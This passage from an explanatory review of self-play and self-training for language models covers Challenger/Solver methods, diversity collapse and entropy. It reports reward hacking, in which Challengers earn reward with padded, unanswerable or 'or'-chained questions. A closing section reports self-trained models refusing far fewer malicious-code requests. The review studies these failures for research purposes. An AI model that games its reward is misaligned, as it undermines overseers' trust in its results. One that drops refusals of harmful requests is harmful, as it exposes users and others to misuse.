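If a Challenger is rewarded only for difficulty, training makes it repeat the kinds of question that have earned reward before. This is the same sharpening that narrows a model's answers. Suppose the Challenger writes four questions, and the Solver's answers split evenly on one, a number-sequence puzzle, but mostly agree on the other three. The sequence puzzle earns the most reward, so the update makes such puzzles more common in the next batch. The new puzzles earn just as much, because the Solver is frozen and doesn't get better at them.

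R-Zero's repetition penalty lowers each question's reward by the share of the batch that resembles it, which is often too little. If sequence puzzles make up 30% of a batch and the software recognizes them all as similar, a puzzle with a difficulty reward of 0.9 still earns 0.6, more than a new kind of question with a difficulty reward of 0.5. The penalty can even stop working as the puzzles become more common. GRPO compares each question only with the others in its group, so if all of them are sequence puzzles, they all lose the same amount and the penalty cancels out.

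The software also has to recognize the puzzles as similar, but BLEU only compares word sequences. If it sorted that 30% into 22 equal groups, each puzzle would lose about 0.014 instead of 0.3. The number 22 comes from *Questioning the Questions* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which had a stronger model, GPT-5.6-Sol, sort 200 of R-Zero's fifth-round questions by the mathematics they involve. R-Zero's own method had split the largest type into 22 groups. The five largest types grew from 17% of the questions in the first round to 69% in the fifth.

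Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2026), in *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution*, trace the problem to a difference between games and language. In Go, a player can give an opponent a hard position only by playing well, but a Challenger can earn its reward with any template that makes the Solver's answers disagree, even a merely vague one.

### Longer questions can look more varied

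Yu and colleagues tracked the variety of R-Zero's questions with a score based on pairs of neighbouring words. It fell from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 training steps, then rose again largely because the questions became much longer. A 30-word question contains 29 such pairs and a 300-word question contains 299, so padding adds distinct pairs even if the underlying problem is always the same. This explanation assumes that the score counts distinct pairs. A score that divided this count by the total number of pairs would normally fall as the text got longer, because common pairs such as "of the" recur.

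Yu and colleagues also attribute the rising difficulty of R-Zero's questions to length. They call this reward hacking because, in their view, the questions became wordier without requiring deeper reasoning. Their curves show length and difficulty rising together, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. Having the same model answer the questions again with the padding removed would show how much of the difficulty came from length.

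Scores based on wording can also miss a collapse. When Dineen and colleagues ran their own version of R-Zero for five rounds, Self-BLEU, which applies BLEU to a whole set of questions, stayed flat throughout. Both the entropy of the Challenger's output and the Vendi score, which estimates how many different kinds of question a set contains, had stopped changing by the second round. If they are right that nearly all the narrowing happens between the first and second rounds, a remedy that starts in the third may come too late.

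### Different words, same algebra

Li and colleagues, whose R-Diverse tries to correct the problem, provide the clearest evidence that R-Zero's penalty misses repetition. By their measures, questions grew more alike as training went on, both within each round and compared with earlier rounds, even though the penalty fell, which would suggest growing variety.

They name two causes. What they call the Local Diversity Illusion arises because the penalty compares questions only within a batch, so the Challenger can return to an earlier round's questions at no cost. In different rounds, it asked three times for the number of ways to arrange the letters of "MATHEMATICS" with no two vowels adjacent, changing only the opening words. The Surface Diversity Illusion arises because BLEU compares words, while the Solver learns from the skills a question exercises. These two problems share few words:

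- A farmer keeps chickens and rabbits, which have 35 heads and 94 legs between them. How many rabbits are there?
- A car park holds 35 vehicles, all of them motorcycles or cars, with 94 wheels in total. How many are cars?

Both questions lead to the equations x + y = 35 and 2x + 4y = 94 and have the answer 12, so a Solver that has mastered one learns almost nothing from the other.

R-Diverse replaces BLEU with a comparison of code. A code-writing model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, turns each question into a short Python function that would solve it. The model is instructed to make all the numbers inputs to the function and to replace names such as "rabbits" with x and y, so the two problems above produce nearly the same function. Another model converts each function into a list of numbers called an embedding, and the cosine similarity of two embeddings measures how alike the questions are. R-Diverse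 never runs the code, so it doesn't have to be correct.

A memory bank addresses the repetition between rounds. It stores the embeddings of earlier questions that passed the difficulty filter, and each new question pays a penalty for resembling them:

penalty = ½ × (highest similarity − 0.5) + ½ × (average similarity − 0.25)

A negative bracket counts as zero. If a new question has a similarity of 0.9 with its closest predecessor and an average similarity of 0.35 with the bank, it loses 0.2 + 0.05 = 0.25. R-Diverse's difficulty reward peaks at 0.5, so this penalty removes at least half of it. The average matters because a question can differ from every earlier question and still belong to a heavily used topic. The bank also supplies 30% of the Solver's training questions, which helps the Solver retain older skills as the new questions change.

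The table gives average scores on seven mathematics tests.

| Model | Untrained | R-Zero, round 3 | R-Zero, round 5 | R-Diverse, round 3 | R-Diverse, round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 42.58 | 49.07 | 42.9 | 50.68 | 52.59 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.18 | 54.69 | 53.1 | 55.40 | 56.46 |

With R-Diverse, the 8B model also improved in every round. Removing the memory bank lowered the 4B model's score to 49.62, and removing the code comparison lowered it to 50.50. Li and colleagues compare both scores with the round 5 score of 52.59. If the two lower scores also come from round 5, either component alone prevented most of R-Zero's decline.

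Li and colleagues also had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, compare each new question with the three most similar earlier ones. It labelled 71% of R-Zero's questions duplicates at first and 84% by the end, while R-Diverse's share fell from 59% to 53%. These percentages are probably too high, because GPT-4o was told to count two problems as duplicates if both use the same core method, such as the quadratic formula, and to lean toward "duplicate" when in doubt. A close match also becomes more likely as the bank of earlier questions grows, which could account for some of R-Zero's rise but not for the fall in R-Diverse's share.

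Another test, which covered R-Diverse but not R-Zero, bears on concept drift. The researchers gave the untrained model and the Solver from every round the same 200 questions from each round's Challenger, and used GPT-4o's answers as the correct ones. On the fifth-round questions, the untrained model scored 39.0% and the fifth-round Solver 50.5%. The questions had become harder, but the Solver had become better at answering them, which is the opposite of drift.

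Other groups have had less success with the method. Li, Huang and colleagues rebuilt R-Diverse from its published description and ran it for five rounds on the 4B model. Its best score was 49.82, compared with 49.10 for R-Zero. The rebuilt version may differ from the original in important ways. But in Wang and colleagues' fifteen-round comparison, R-Diverse eventually declined about as much as R-Zero. Reducing repetition seems to help, but it hasn't made the improvement permanent.

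### Does more variety produce a better Solver?

Dineen and colleagues tried a much cruder way to keep questions varied, which they call vocabulary dropout. Before each batch, their software blocks a random 15% or 25% of the Challenger's tokens, apart from a few it needs for formatting. The Challenger can't settle on one phrasing because some of the words may be blocked in the next batch.

Blocking 25% of the tokens raised the 8B model's average after five rounds from 39.4 to 43.8 but lowered the 4B model's from 38.3 to 36.5. Blocking 15% raised the 4B model's average to 39.3. Dineen and colleagues suggest that a larger model has more ways to express the same thing and can work around the blocked tokens.

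They then tested the effect of the questions separately from the noise in the answers. They took the fifth-round questions from the 8B runs, kept only those whose stated answer matched one from GPT-5-mini, and trained a fresh 4B model on them. The model averaged 30.1 before training, 38.2 after training on questions from the ordinary loop, and 41.3 after training on questions from the dropout loop. Variety therefore seems to help in itself, but even the narrow set of questions produced most of the gain.

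More variety isn't always better, though. *Questioning the Questions* introduces R-Quest, a method in which a frozen copy of the untrained model compares each new question with eight others from the batch. If it classes any of them as the same type of exercise, the new question earns no difficulty reward. A question whose type makes up 10% of the batch passes this check about 43% of the time (0.9⁸), and one whose type makes up 30% passes about 6% of the time. Comparing each question with sixteen others instead of eight reduced the share of the five largest types in the fourth round from 30.0% to 16.8%, but it also lowered the Solver's mathematics scores in every round. Li, Huang and colleagues suspect that the stricter check removed harder versions of familiar exercises, which are repetitive but still worth practising.

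### Questions with no answer

A Challenger can also make questions harder by piling on conditions. Li and colleagues print R-Zero's questions from successive rounds to show that they become more sophisticated. One from the fifth round uses φ(n), the count of numbers up to n that share no factor with n except 1. A number n is called "super-divisible" if dividing φ(n) by each divisor of n leaves a prime remainder, and the task is to find the smallest such n that also meets another condition. But 1 divides every number and leaves a remainder of 0, which isn't prime, so no number is super-divisible.

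A question from the fourth round has a similar flaw. It calls for arrangements of "MATHEMATICS" in which the vowels stand together in alphabetical order and no two identical letters touch. No such arrangement exists, because alphabetical order puts the word's two As side by side. Solvers must also find the probability that the last letter is M, which is meaningless without any valid arrangements.

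Questions with no right answer can earn a high reward because the Solver's attempts at them scatter. If about half of the attempts happen to agree, the question looks ideally difficult. GPT-5.6-Sol judged 76.5% of R-Zero's first-round questions to be valid, but only 39.5% of its fifth-round questions. The difficulty filter lowered the valid share of fifth-round questions further, to about 28%. It discards high-agreement questions, which are probably valid more often than the rest.

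To test whether these questions do harm, Li, Huang and colleagues trained the 4B model on 1,273 questions, of which 507 were invalid. They then repeated the training after GPT-5.6-Sol had repaired the invalid questions, changing their difficulty as little as possible. The two models improved at a similar pace at first, but the one trained on the original questions ended at 46.54 and the one trained on the repaired set at 49.91.

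Invalid questions may do more harm than repetitive ones in the long run. The full R-Quest method also trains the Solver to recognize invalid questions, and rejects the ones it flags. When R-Quest ran for ten rounds without the repetition check, its performance declined mildly but stayed above the untrained model's. Without the validity check, performance collapsed in the later rounds. The comparison isn't entirely even, because the Solver learned to check validity with outside help. It trained on about 1,900 questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had labelled, including 802 valid ones with reviewed answers, and kept training on some of them in every round.

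R-Zero, which has neither of these checks, peaked at 49.10 in the third round of this experiment and fell to 34.60 by the tenth. The untrained model scored 46.17 under the same conditions. This is the clearest evidence so far that R-Zero can leave a model worse than before training.

R-Zero's questions can also become too easy, as they did in Dineen and colleagues' version. Between the first and second rounds, the average share of the Solver's answers that agreed rose from 71% to 92% for the 8B model and from 50% to 86% for the 4B model. One question from the 8B Challenger was a word problem about trays of cookies that a young child could solve. By the fifth round, only 6.4% of that Challenger's questions fell within the intended range of difficulty. That low share doesn't fit well with their explanation that the Challenger settles on templates that earn reward, because most of these questions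 would have earned none. Their version also trains the Solver on the Challenger's stated answers instead of the majority vote, which may be why it behaved differently.

### When a proof checker marks every answer

*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a long experiment in which a reliable checker marked every answer, which rules out invalid questions and wrong labels as causes of any failure. The researchers trained DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B to prove theorems in Lean, a programming language for mathematics whose compiler accepts a proof only if every step is correct. The model's developers had already trained it extensively on Lean. The researchers started with 3,323 theorems, ranging from school to undergraduate level, and tried to prove as many as possible.

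Their method, Self-Guided Self-Play, uses copies of this model in three roles. In each round, the Challenger (the Conjecturer in the paper) takes each theorem the Solver has not yet proved and writes a simpler, related one. The Solver attempts each original and each new theorem eight times. It then trains on its correct proofs of the theorems it proved in at most half of its attempts.

The Challenger's reward is the product of two scores. One is for difficulty. It is zero if the Solver never proves the new theorem, or if the theorem is among the easiest 30% of the batch. Otherwise it is 1 minus the Solver's success rate, so a theorem proved once in eight attempts scores 0.875. The other score comes from the Guide, a frozen copy of the model that rates each new theorem in three ways:

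- relevance to the unproved theorem, from 0 to 5
- complexity of the conclusion, from 0 to 4
- whether it contains unnecessary assumptions, 0 for no and 1 for yes

The Guide's score is relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − unnecessary assumptions). A highly relevant theorem with a simple conclusion and no unnecessary assumptions gets the maximum of 8. If complexity is 3 or 4, the score is zero however relevant the theorem is. The Guide's score is multiplied by the difficulty score, so a theorem with a Guide score of zero earns nothing for its difficulty.

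Bailey and colleagues also ran the method without the Guide, so only difficulty counted. After about 4 million attempted proofs and generated theorems, the Challenger began to write long conclusions that joined many claims with "or". Eventually, more than 80% of its theorems had this form, compared with fewer than 10% of the original theorems. The conclusions also grew to nearly ten times the original length.

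Such statements are probably an easy way to make a theorem harder without making it false. "A or B or C" is true if any one of the claims is, so a Challenger can start with a provable claim and attach any number of irrelevant ones. The Solver then has more to read and more ways to go wrong. If it still succeeds occasionally, the Challenger gets a high reward. The Lean compiler doesn't prevent this, because it checks only whether a proof is correct, not whether the theorem was worth proving.

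The researchers also tested the other parts of the method. They estimated each version's ceiling by fitting an S-shaped curve to the share of the original theorems that version had proved so far, then extending the curve.

| Challenger sees an unproved theorem | Challenger trains | Guide | Result on the original theorems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Best, with an estimated ceiling of 67.1% |
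| Yes | Yes | No | Estimated ceiling of 65.5% |
| Yes | No | No | Worse than both versions above, but better than reinforcement learning alone |
| No | Yes | No | No better than reinforcement learning alone |

"Reinforcement learning alone" means training only on the original theorems, with no Challenger. A frozen Challenger avoids the collapse because it never learns to exploit the reward, but the Solver soon learns to prove the kinds of theorem this Challenger writes. A Challenger that trains without seeing the unproved theorems writes many difficult theorems, but they don't help with the original ones. Tying the questions to the unproved theorems therefore made more difference than the Guide did.

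The version without the Guide collapsed dramatically into "or" statements, yet its estimated ceiling was only 1.6 percentage points lower, or about 53 theorems. When Bailey and colleagues refitted the curve to random halves of the data from their main run, the ceiling varied by about 1.1%, and separate training runs could differ by more. Still, the version with the Guide led throughout training, so its advantage is probably real. The version without it produced more theorems that the Solver could train on but proved fewer of the original ones, so much of that extra practice was wasted.

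These figures count every theorem the Solver has ever proved, a total that can never fall, so they can't show whether the collapse made the Solver worse. *Survive or Collapse* (2026) suggests that reliable checking protects the Solver. In its self-play experiments, a strict filter on the training data prevented collapse whatever the reward, and no reward prevented it without the filter. The compiler in the Lean experiments is this kind of filter. It keeps false proofs out of the Solver's training, but it can't stop the questions from becoming useless.

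### The results with the Guide

With the Guide, the method took fewer than 80 rounds to pass the best that reinforcement learning alone could reach, and its estimated ceiling was 7% higher than that. Self-Guided Self-Play proved almost 10% of the 1,346 theorems that reinforcement learning had left unproved after 4 million attempts, though it made 8 million attempts itself. The Solver's training algorithm also mattered, because one that made its proofs too uniform left the Challenger with almost nothing to learn from.

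After 200 rounds, the 7-billion-parameter model had also proved more of the theorems than DeepSeek-Prover-V2-671B, a model almost a hundred times larger, proved in four attempts at each. The comparison favours the small model, which had about 1,600 attempts at each theorem and gets credit if any succeeded. But the extra attempts alone don't explain the result, because the method also beat a version that kept sampling proofs without any training. The Solver itself improved too, as its chance of proving an original theorem in eight attempts rose steadily.

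### How much of the guidance is the model's own?

Bailey and colleagues call the method self-guided because the Guide starts as a copy of the same model as the Challenger and the Solver, but the standards it applies came from people. The researchers ran a long trial, read the theorems the Challenger produced, identified their flaws and told the Guide to mark down theorems with those flaws. They did this repeatedly, and report that the details of the Guide's instructions greatly affect what the Challenger writes.

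The final instructions closely describe the collapse. They define the highest level of complexity partly as a conclusion that joins three or more largely unrelated claims with "or", and the formula scores such a theorem zero. The small share of "or" statements in the guided run therefore shows that the model could apply a rule against them, but not that it would have recognized the problem by itself. A stricter test of self-guidance would use instructions that people wrote before seeing any of the collapsed theorems.

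The Guide also needed some outside training. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B had become so specialized in Lean that it rated theorems in the required format only 54.7% of the time. Training the Guide on 2,048 examples from GPT-4.1 mini raised this to over 99%. The original theorems, which kept the Challenger's work relevant, also came from an existing collection.

Still, this is a small amount of human work for a run that produced more than 6 billion tokens. People had to notice the fault and describe it, but after that the model could check every new theorem without them. However, the instructions cover only the faults that people had already seen. A Challenger that trains for longer may start producing theorems that are hard and useless in a new way, and a frozen Guide would have no rule against them. Bailey and colleagues expect that the hardest problems will require a Guide that also learns, for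 example from which theorems helped the Solver prove the original ones.

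## Why do the answers lose variety?

Training that favours a model's usual ways of solving problems can remove correct but less common ones. The model then gets more questions right on the first try, but fewer when given many tries, because some questions need one of the lost methods.

Suppose a model uses method A in 90% of its samples and method B in 10%. On nine ordinary questions, A always works and B works half the time. On one harder question, A always gives the same wrong answer and B always works. Training then cuts B's share to 0.5%.

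| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pass@1, ordinary questions | 95.0% | 99.8% |
| Pass@1, harder question | 10.0% | 0.5% |
| Pass@1, all ten | 86.5% | 89.8% |
| Pass@16, harder question | 81.5% | 7.7% |
| Pass@16, all ten | 98.1% | 90.8% |

The last two rows fall because all 16 samples now miss method B about 92% of the time (0.995¹⁶), up from 19% before (0.9¹⁶). A majority vote would not show the loss, since it gets the nine ordinary questions right and the harder one wrong both before and after.

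Majority-vote training pushes B out because it rewards B less often than A on the ordinary questions. On the harder question, it also rewards A's wrong answer and penalizes B's correct one.

### EVOL-RL

Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving Language Models without Labels*, call this process selection-induced diversity collapse. They argue that it is especially harmful when a model labels its own data, because the model's answers after one update determine the labels for the next by majority vote. If the majority answer is wrong, the model can correct it only by building on correct minority answers, which training keeps making rarer.

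Researchers trained the 4B and 8B Qwen3 models with TTRL, the majority-vote method, on three sets of mathematics problems and tested them on five benchmarks. In the 30 resulting comparisons with the untrained models, pass@1 rose in 28 and pass@16 fell in 24. The largest fall in pass@16 came when the 8B model trained on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME. On those problems, its pass@1 rose from 12.0% to 20.0%, while its pass@16 fell from 39.4% to 20.0%. Because the two final scores are equal, the trained model must have solved the same six problems in every attempt and never solved the other 24.

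Their alternative, EVOL-RL, keeps the majority vote but also rewards unusual reasoning. The model writes 64 answers to each question, and a random 32 of them go into the update. Answers that match the majority earn between 0.5 and 1, and other valid answers earn between −1 and −0.5. An answer's place within its range depends on its novelty. Another model converts the reasoning into embeddings, and the software calculates:

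novelty = 1 − ½ × (average similarity to answers in the same group) − ½ × (highest similarity to any answer)

The two groups are the majority and the minority. A majority answer with similarities of 0.8 and 0.9 has a novelty of 0.15, and one with similarities of 0.6 and 0.7 has a novelty of 0.35. If these are the least and most novel answers in the majority, the first gets 0.5 and the second gets 1.

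Because the ranges never overlap, EVOL-RL still penalizes a correct answer when the majority is wrong, though less severely if its reasoning is unusual. When every answer agrees, TTRL makes no update, but EVOL-RL keeps training because its rewards still differ, favouring the less common lines of reasoning. EVOL-RL supports this with a small reward for entropy and a higher limit on how much one update can raise a token's probability.

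The table shows results for the 4B model trained on the MATH training set, with pass@1 before the slash and pass@16 after it.

| Test | Untrained | TTRL | EVOL-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 67.4 / 89.6 | 75.4 / 86.9 | 80.0 / 93.3 |
| AIME 2024 | 10.0 / 32.4 | 12.1 / 23.2 | 20.7 / 47.6 |
| AIME 2025 | 5.5 / 30.0 | 6.8 / 28.6 | 17.5 / 39.9 |
| AMC | 39.3 / 75.2 | 42.5 / 75.2 | 51.4 / 80.3 |
| GPQA | 34.4 / 85.6 | 36.5 / 81.4 | 37.2 / 88.7 |

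Over all 30 combinations, EVOL-RL beat TTRL by an average of 5.3 points on pass@1 and 11.8 on pass@16. The GPQA figures for pass@16 mean little, because these science questions have four options and random guessing would find the right answer within 16 tries 99% of the time. On the other tests, EVOL-RL's advantage is large and fairly consistent, and it also appeared in an 8-billion-parameter OctoThinker model. In a 35-billion-parameter model, 30 steps of TTRL raised pass@16 instead of lowering it, and EVOL-RL raised it further. That run may have been too short for the loss of variety to appear.

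Whether variety itself produced these gains is less certain. Between steps 40 and 105 of one run, EVOL-RL's average response grew from 593 to 1,983 tokens, while TTRL's shrank from 524 to 488, and longer reasoning can raise accuracy on its own. Removing individual parts of EVOL-RL gave mixed results. After training on MATH-500, dropping the novelty reward cut pass@16 on the 2024 AIME from 43.2% to 27.0%. After training on the AIME problems, dropping the entropy reward did more harm, cutting pass@1 from 20.6% to 10.0%. But dropping the higher update limit as well left pass@1 at 16.6%, so either the parts interact or single runs are noisy.

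Zhou and colleagues also looked for correct minority answers directly. Among questions whose majority answer was wrong, the share with at least one correct answer fell from 46.6% to 34.4% over 180 steps of TTRL, while under EVOL-RL it stayed near 50%. TTRL's fall probably overstates the loss, because its pass@16 on MATH-500 barely changed over the same steps, from 88.3% to 88.0%, so only a few questions lost all their correct answers. Most of the missing minority answers had probably become the majority answer, which took their questions out of the count. EVOL-RL's gain is more impressive, because its pass@16 rose from 89.3% to 93.9%.

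### True labels narrow a model too

Wrong labels can't fully explain the loss of variety, because the same components also help when the labels are right. When Zhou and colleagues added these components to ordinary training on correct answers, pass@16 rose by 12.7 points on the 2024 AIME and 9.0 points on the 2025 AIME.

Researchers had seen narrowing with true labels before. Wu, Li and Liu (2024), in *Progress or Regress?*, named it "self-improvement reversal". They trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on their own answers for several rounds, using true answers to sort right from wrong. Pass@1 generally rose for four or five rounds, then levelled off or slipped. They also drew 50 answers to each problem from one of the models, Mistral-7B. Both correct and incorrect answers became less varied in wording, in meaning and in the equations they used.

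Wu and colleagues then took the problems that the first-round model had missed but a later model solved, and gave the first-round model up to 64 tries at each. It solved nearly all of them, so later rounds had mostly taught the model to pick answers it could already produce. They also trained on grade-school word problems and tested on less familiar algebra. Accuracy fell with two of the three training methods. The third, which uses pairs of right and wrong answers, raised overall accuracy but widened the gap between the easiest and hardest problems.

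*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) turned this into a general challenge to reinforcement learning, concluding that it makes existing solutions easier to sample without adding new ones. In one run on true answers, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily fell. On Minerva, a set of technical questions, a model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems in 128 tries before reinforcement learning than after. On the 2024 AIME, the original model could also solve nearly every problem that a trained model could. Yue and colleagues checked by hand that the original model's rare successes on hard problems came mostly from valid reasoning, not lucky guesses.

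Researchers who replied later mostly accept the measurements but dispute what they mean. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, attribute the loss of variety to training too long on problems the model can already solve. (RLVR is reinforcement learning in which the reward depends on a check, such as comparison with a list of true answers.) Training more often reinforces the correct solutions that the model samples more often, so these crowd out the rest. Between the 5th and 20th passes through the training data, average pass@1 on two tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

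Chen and colleagues also found that early in training, the model became able to solve some problems that the untrained model had failed in all 256 tries. It lost the ability to solve a larger number of others, so the gains didn't show in the average. When they trained only on problems where all eight samples had failed, pass@256 rose above the untrained model's on difficult tests. Training on such problems can only make wrong answers less likely, but the model could apparently still find right ones. This is good evidence against the strongest version of the claim by Yue and colleagues.

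Todd Zhou (2026) explains which problems a model loses the ability to solve in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*. If a correct method appears in 10% of the model's answers, a group of eight samples contains no example of it 43% of the time. At 1%, that rises to 92%. GRPO makes no update when every sample fails, so the method isn't reinforced on the question that requires it, while updates on easier questions keep changing the shared parameters. Zhou tested a remedy that keeps the model close to its original behaviour on any question where all eight samples from the model before RL training fail. Across three training runs, it improved both pass@1 and performance over many tries compared with ordinary GRPO.

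The average narrowing may also be small. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained five models on true answers and found that mean pass@256 fell by only 0.5 points. When they added a few worked solutions from a teacher for problems near the limit of each model's ability, mean pass@256 rose to 9.8 points above that of the untrained models. This shows how much outside solutions can add, but not that a model can find new methods alone.

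Part of the dispute is about what "new" means. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) counts a skill as new only if the untrained model could not succeed in any number of tries. A language model gives every token some probability, so with unrestricted sampling it could eventually write any solution, and no skill would qualify. In practice, a claim about new abilities therefore needs to specify the number of tries allowed.

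Self-made labels add two problems to this general narrowing. Training on majority-vote labels penalizes a rare correct answer for as long as it remains in the minority, whereas training on true labels rewards it whenever it appears. The vote also depends on whichever answers remain, so lost variety can corrupt the labels themselves, which can't happen with true labels. This fits the finding that TTRL often fell behind the untrained model within 16 tries, while models trained on true labels usually fell behind only after tens or hundreds of tries. Those results come from different experiments, so the comparison is only suggestive.

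### Does low entropy cause the failure?

Variety in a model's answers usually falls along with its entropy. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, found a simple relation between entropy H and performance R in training with true labels:

R = −a × e^H + b

The positive constants a and b depend on the model and data. If a is 20 and b is 60, performance is about 27% at an entropy of 0.5 (here measured with natural logarithms) and 40% at zero entropy. By this formula, a model improves only as its entropy falls, and its performance can't exceed b − a, the value at zero entropy.

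Most of the fall in entropy and most of the gains happen early in training. After the first 200 steps, about a twelfth of the training, entropy had fallen by 73% and the eleven models had made 76% of their eventual gains, according to Leon Ericsson's 2025 summary of the paper.

Entropy falls because training mostly strengthens choices that were already likely. A model split 90–10 between two tokens has an entropy of 0.47 bits. Raising the likely token to 95% cuts this to 0.29, while raising the rare one to 15% increases it to 0.61. Cui and colleagues therefore limit updates on tokens where high probability and high reward coincide. verl's *Recipe* (2025), their page in a training library's documentation, reports that the better of two versions of this method raised a 32-billion-parameter model's average score on seven tests from 45.8 to 52.2, with more than ten times the entropy of ordinary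 training.

This success also limits what the formula can explain. If models could improve only by losing entropy, a model with ten times as much entropy left should have performed worse. The formula describes how performance and entropy change together under ordinary training, and a smooth curve would fit many pairs of quantities that change steadily over the same period.

*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (Jin, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested the trade-off more directly by holding a model's entropy near its starting level. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME kept rising and passed that of an ordinary run, in which entropy collapsed and accuracy soon levelled off. A model can therefore improve without losing entropy, and losing it probably limits improvement. But entropy is a poor guide to performance in general, because its correlation with pass@64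 during training ranged from 0.59 on the AMC to −0.32 on an instruction-following test.

Restoring entropy after training doesn't fully reverse the loss. Yue and colleagues raised a trained model's sampling temperature until its entropy matched that of the untrained model. Its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the untrained model's. A higher temperature makes every unlikely token more likely, whether it starts a rare correct method or a mistake. In the example at the start of this section, if one token decided between the methods, raising B's probability from 0.5% back to 10% would take a temperature of about 2.4. At that temperature, much of the remaining text would be nonsense.

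High entropy doesn't guarantee progress. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a run in which entropy stayed high but had no useful direction, and accuracy repeatedly rose and fell. In the vanilla loop that Wang and colleagues ran for fifteen rounds, entropy and two measures of wording diversity fluctuated but didn't predict the fall in accuracy.

Lowering entropy on purpose may even help. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) uses low entropy as the only reward and reports better reasoning. But *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) found that a small Qwen model quickly exploited such a reward and training became unstable. Both results are consistent with sharpening, which helps as long as the model's favoured answers are mostly right.

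These experiments suggest that low entropy contributes to failure but is neither necessary nor sufficient for it. It matters more whether the model still produces correct alternatives on the questions where its usual answer is wrong, which average entropy doesn't measure.

### A Challenger without a signal

When a Challenger writes the questions, both roles can stop learning if the Solver's answers lose variety. Bailey and colleagues saw this in their Lean experiments when they trained the Solver with CISPO, which, like GRPO, scores each attempt relative to others at the same problem. The Solver's entropy collapsed, and it began to prove most theorems either every time or never.

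The Challenger gets no reward for a theorem whose success rate is at either extreme, so it had almost nothing to learn from. The final result was essentially the same as that of CISPO without a Challenger. Under the main run's objective, entropy stayed stable and the Challenger learned to write theorems with a range of success rates.

Entropy may not be the whole explanation, because the two training objectives differ in other ways and the researchers did not report a run of CISPO with its entropy kept high. They suggest an entropy reward or a KL penalty as a possible fix. R-Zero has the same weakness, because its Challenger gets no reward when all the Solver's answers agree.

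### When one correct answer is enough

A user who takes the model's first answer may lose nothing when variety falls. In the example with two methods, that user gets more right answers than before. The lost method matters only if someone can recognize its answer as correct, because a correct answer among 256 attempts is of little use without a way to identify it.

The loss of variety matters in practice when a checker can pick out correct answers. A theorem prover can try a thousand proofs and keep the one that compiles, and a programmer can run each candidate program against tests. If pass@256 falls from 75% to 71%, they solve fewer problems with the same effort.

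A self-evolving model at the unguided end of the range has no such checker, but it still needs variety because it learns from differences among its answers. It also uses agreement among those answers to judge which are right, and sharpening makes agreement a less reliable sign of correctness. Jin and colleagues found that training raised the probabilities of both correct and incorrect responses and narrowed the gap between them. A round of training can therefore improve the model's first answers while leaving the next round with less variety to learn from and a less reliable way to identify correct answers.

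## Can self-training also change a model's safety and preferences?

Self-training can make a model more willing to carry out harmful requests, even if it practises only harmless tasks and its test scores improve. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) defines "misevolution" as any self-improvement that leads to unwanted or harmful outcomes without an attacker being involved. The paper studies agents, language models that act on their own by running code or using websites. An agent can misevolve by training its model, storing memories, adding tools or changing its workflow (how it divides a task into steps). Only training changes the model's parameters.

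### Models trained on their own puzzles

Shao and colleagues gave harmful requests to four models before and after the models trained on programming puzzles they had written themselves, using Absolute Zero. The first three score columns show the percentage of responses rated safe, and the last shows the percentage of requests for malicious code that the model refused.

| Starting model | HarmBench | HEx-PHI | SALAD-Bench | RedCode-Gen |
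|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.0 → 59.5 | 59.0 → 56.3 | 75.4 → 69.2 | – |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 64.8 → 57.0 | 70.3 → 58.7 | 78.2 → 70.8 | – |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 70.5 → 63.5 | 70.0 → 59.3 | 82.1 → 72.7 | 31.3 → 0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 66.5 → 60.8 | 55.3 → 45.0 | 73.4 → 67.7 | 32.5 → 5.0 |

All 14 scores fell. The smallest drop on HarmBench could be chance, because it has only 400 requests, but chance is a less likely explanation on SALAD-Bench, which has more than 21,000. On RedCode-Gen, the smaller Coder model refused about 50 of the 160 requests before self-training and one afterwards. When the researchers ran the training themselves for 200 steps and tested two models every ten steps, safety declined gradually.

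The puzzles and solutions contained nothing harmful. But a puzzle always calls for an answer, so the training never rewards a refusal.

The models may have lost less restraint than the decline suggests. The two in the top rows are base models, which have not had the dedicated safety training that chat models receive. Some of their "safe" responses may have been failed attempts to follow the instruction, so the models would look less safe as they got better at following instructions. This explanation is less likely for RedCode-Gen, where only a clear refusal counts as safe.

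Two other self-trained agents, AgentGen and SEAgent, also became less safe. AgentGen started from a 70-billion-parameter Llama chat model. SEAgent learns to operate a computer by practising tasks matched to its current ability. On 140 risky tasks, the share in which SEAgent completed an unsafe action rose from 39.5% to 55.3%.

### Accuracy tests miss the change

The Coder model that stopped refusing requests for malicious code also raised its MATH500 score from 54.0% to 72.6%. Someone who tracked only its accuracy on mathematics would have seen an improvement and missed the change in its refusals.

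Self-training can also make a model safer but less useful. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on self-generated data to refuse requests for political persuasion. Its average rate of unsafe responses on three broader tests fell from 26.26% to 0.14%, but its refusal rate for harmless requests in another test rose from 2% to 74%.

### Memory, tools and workflows

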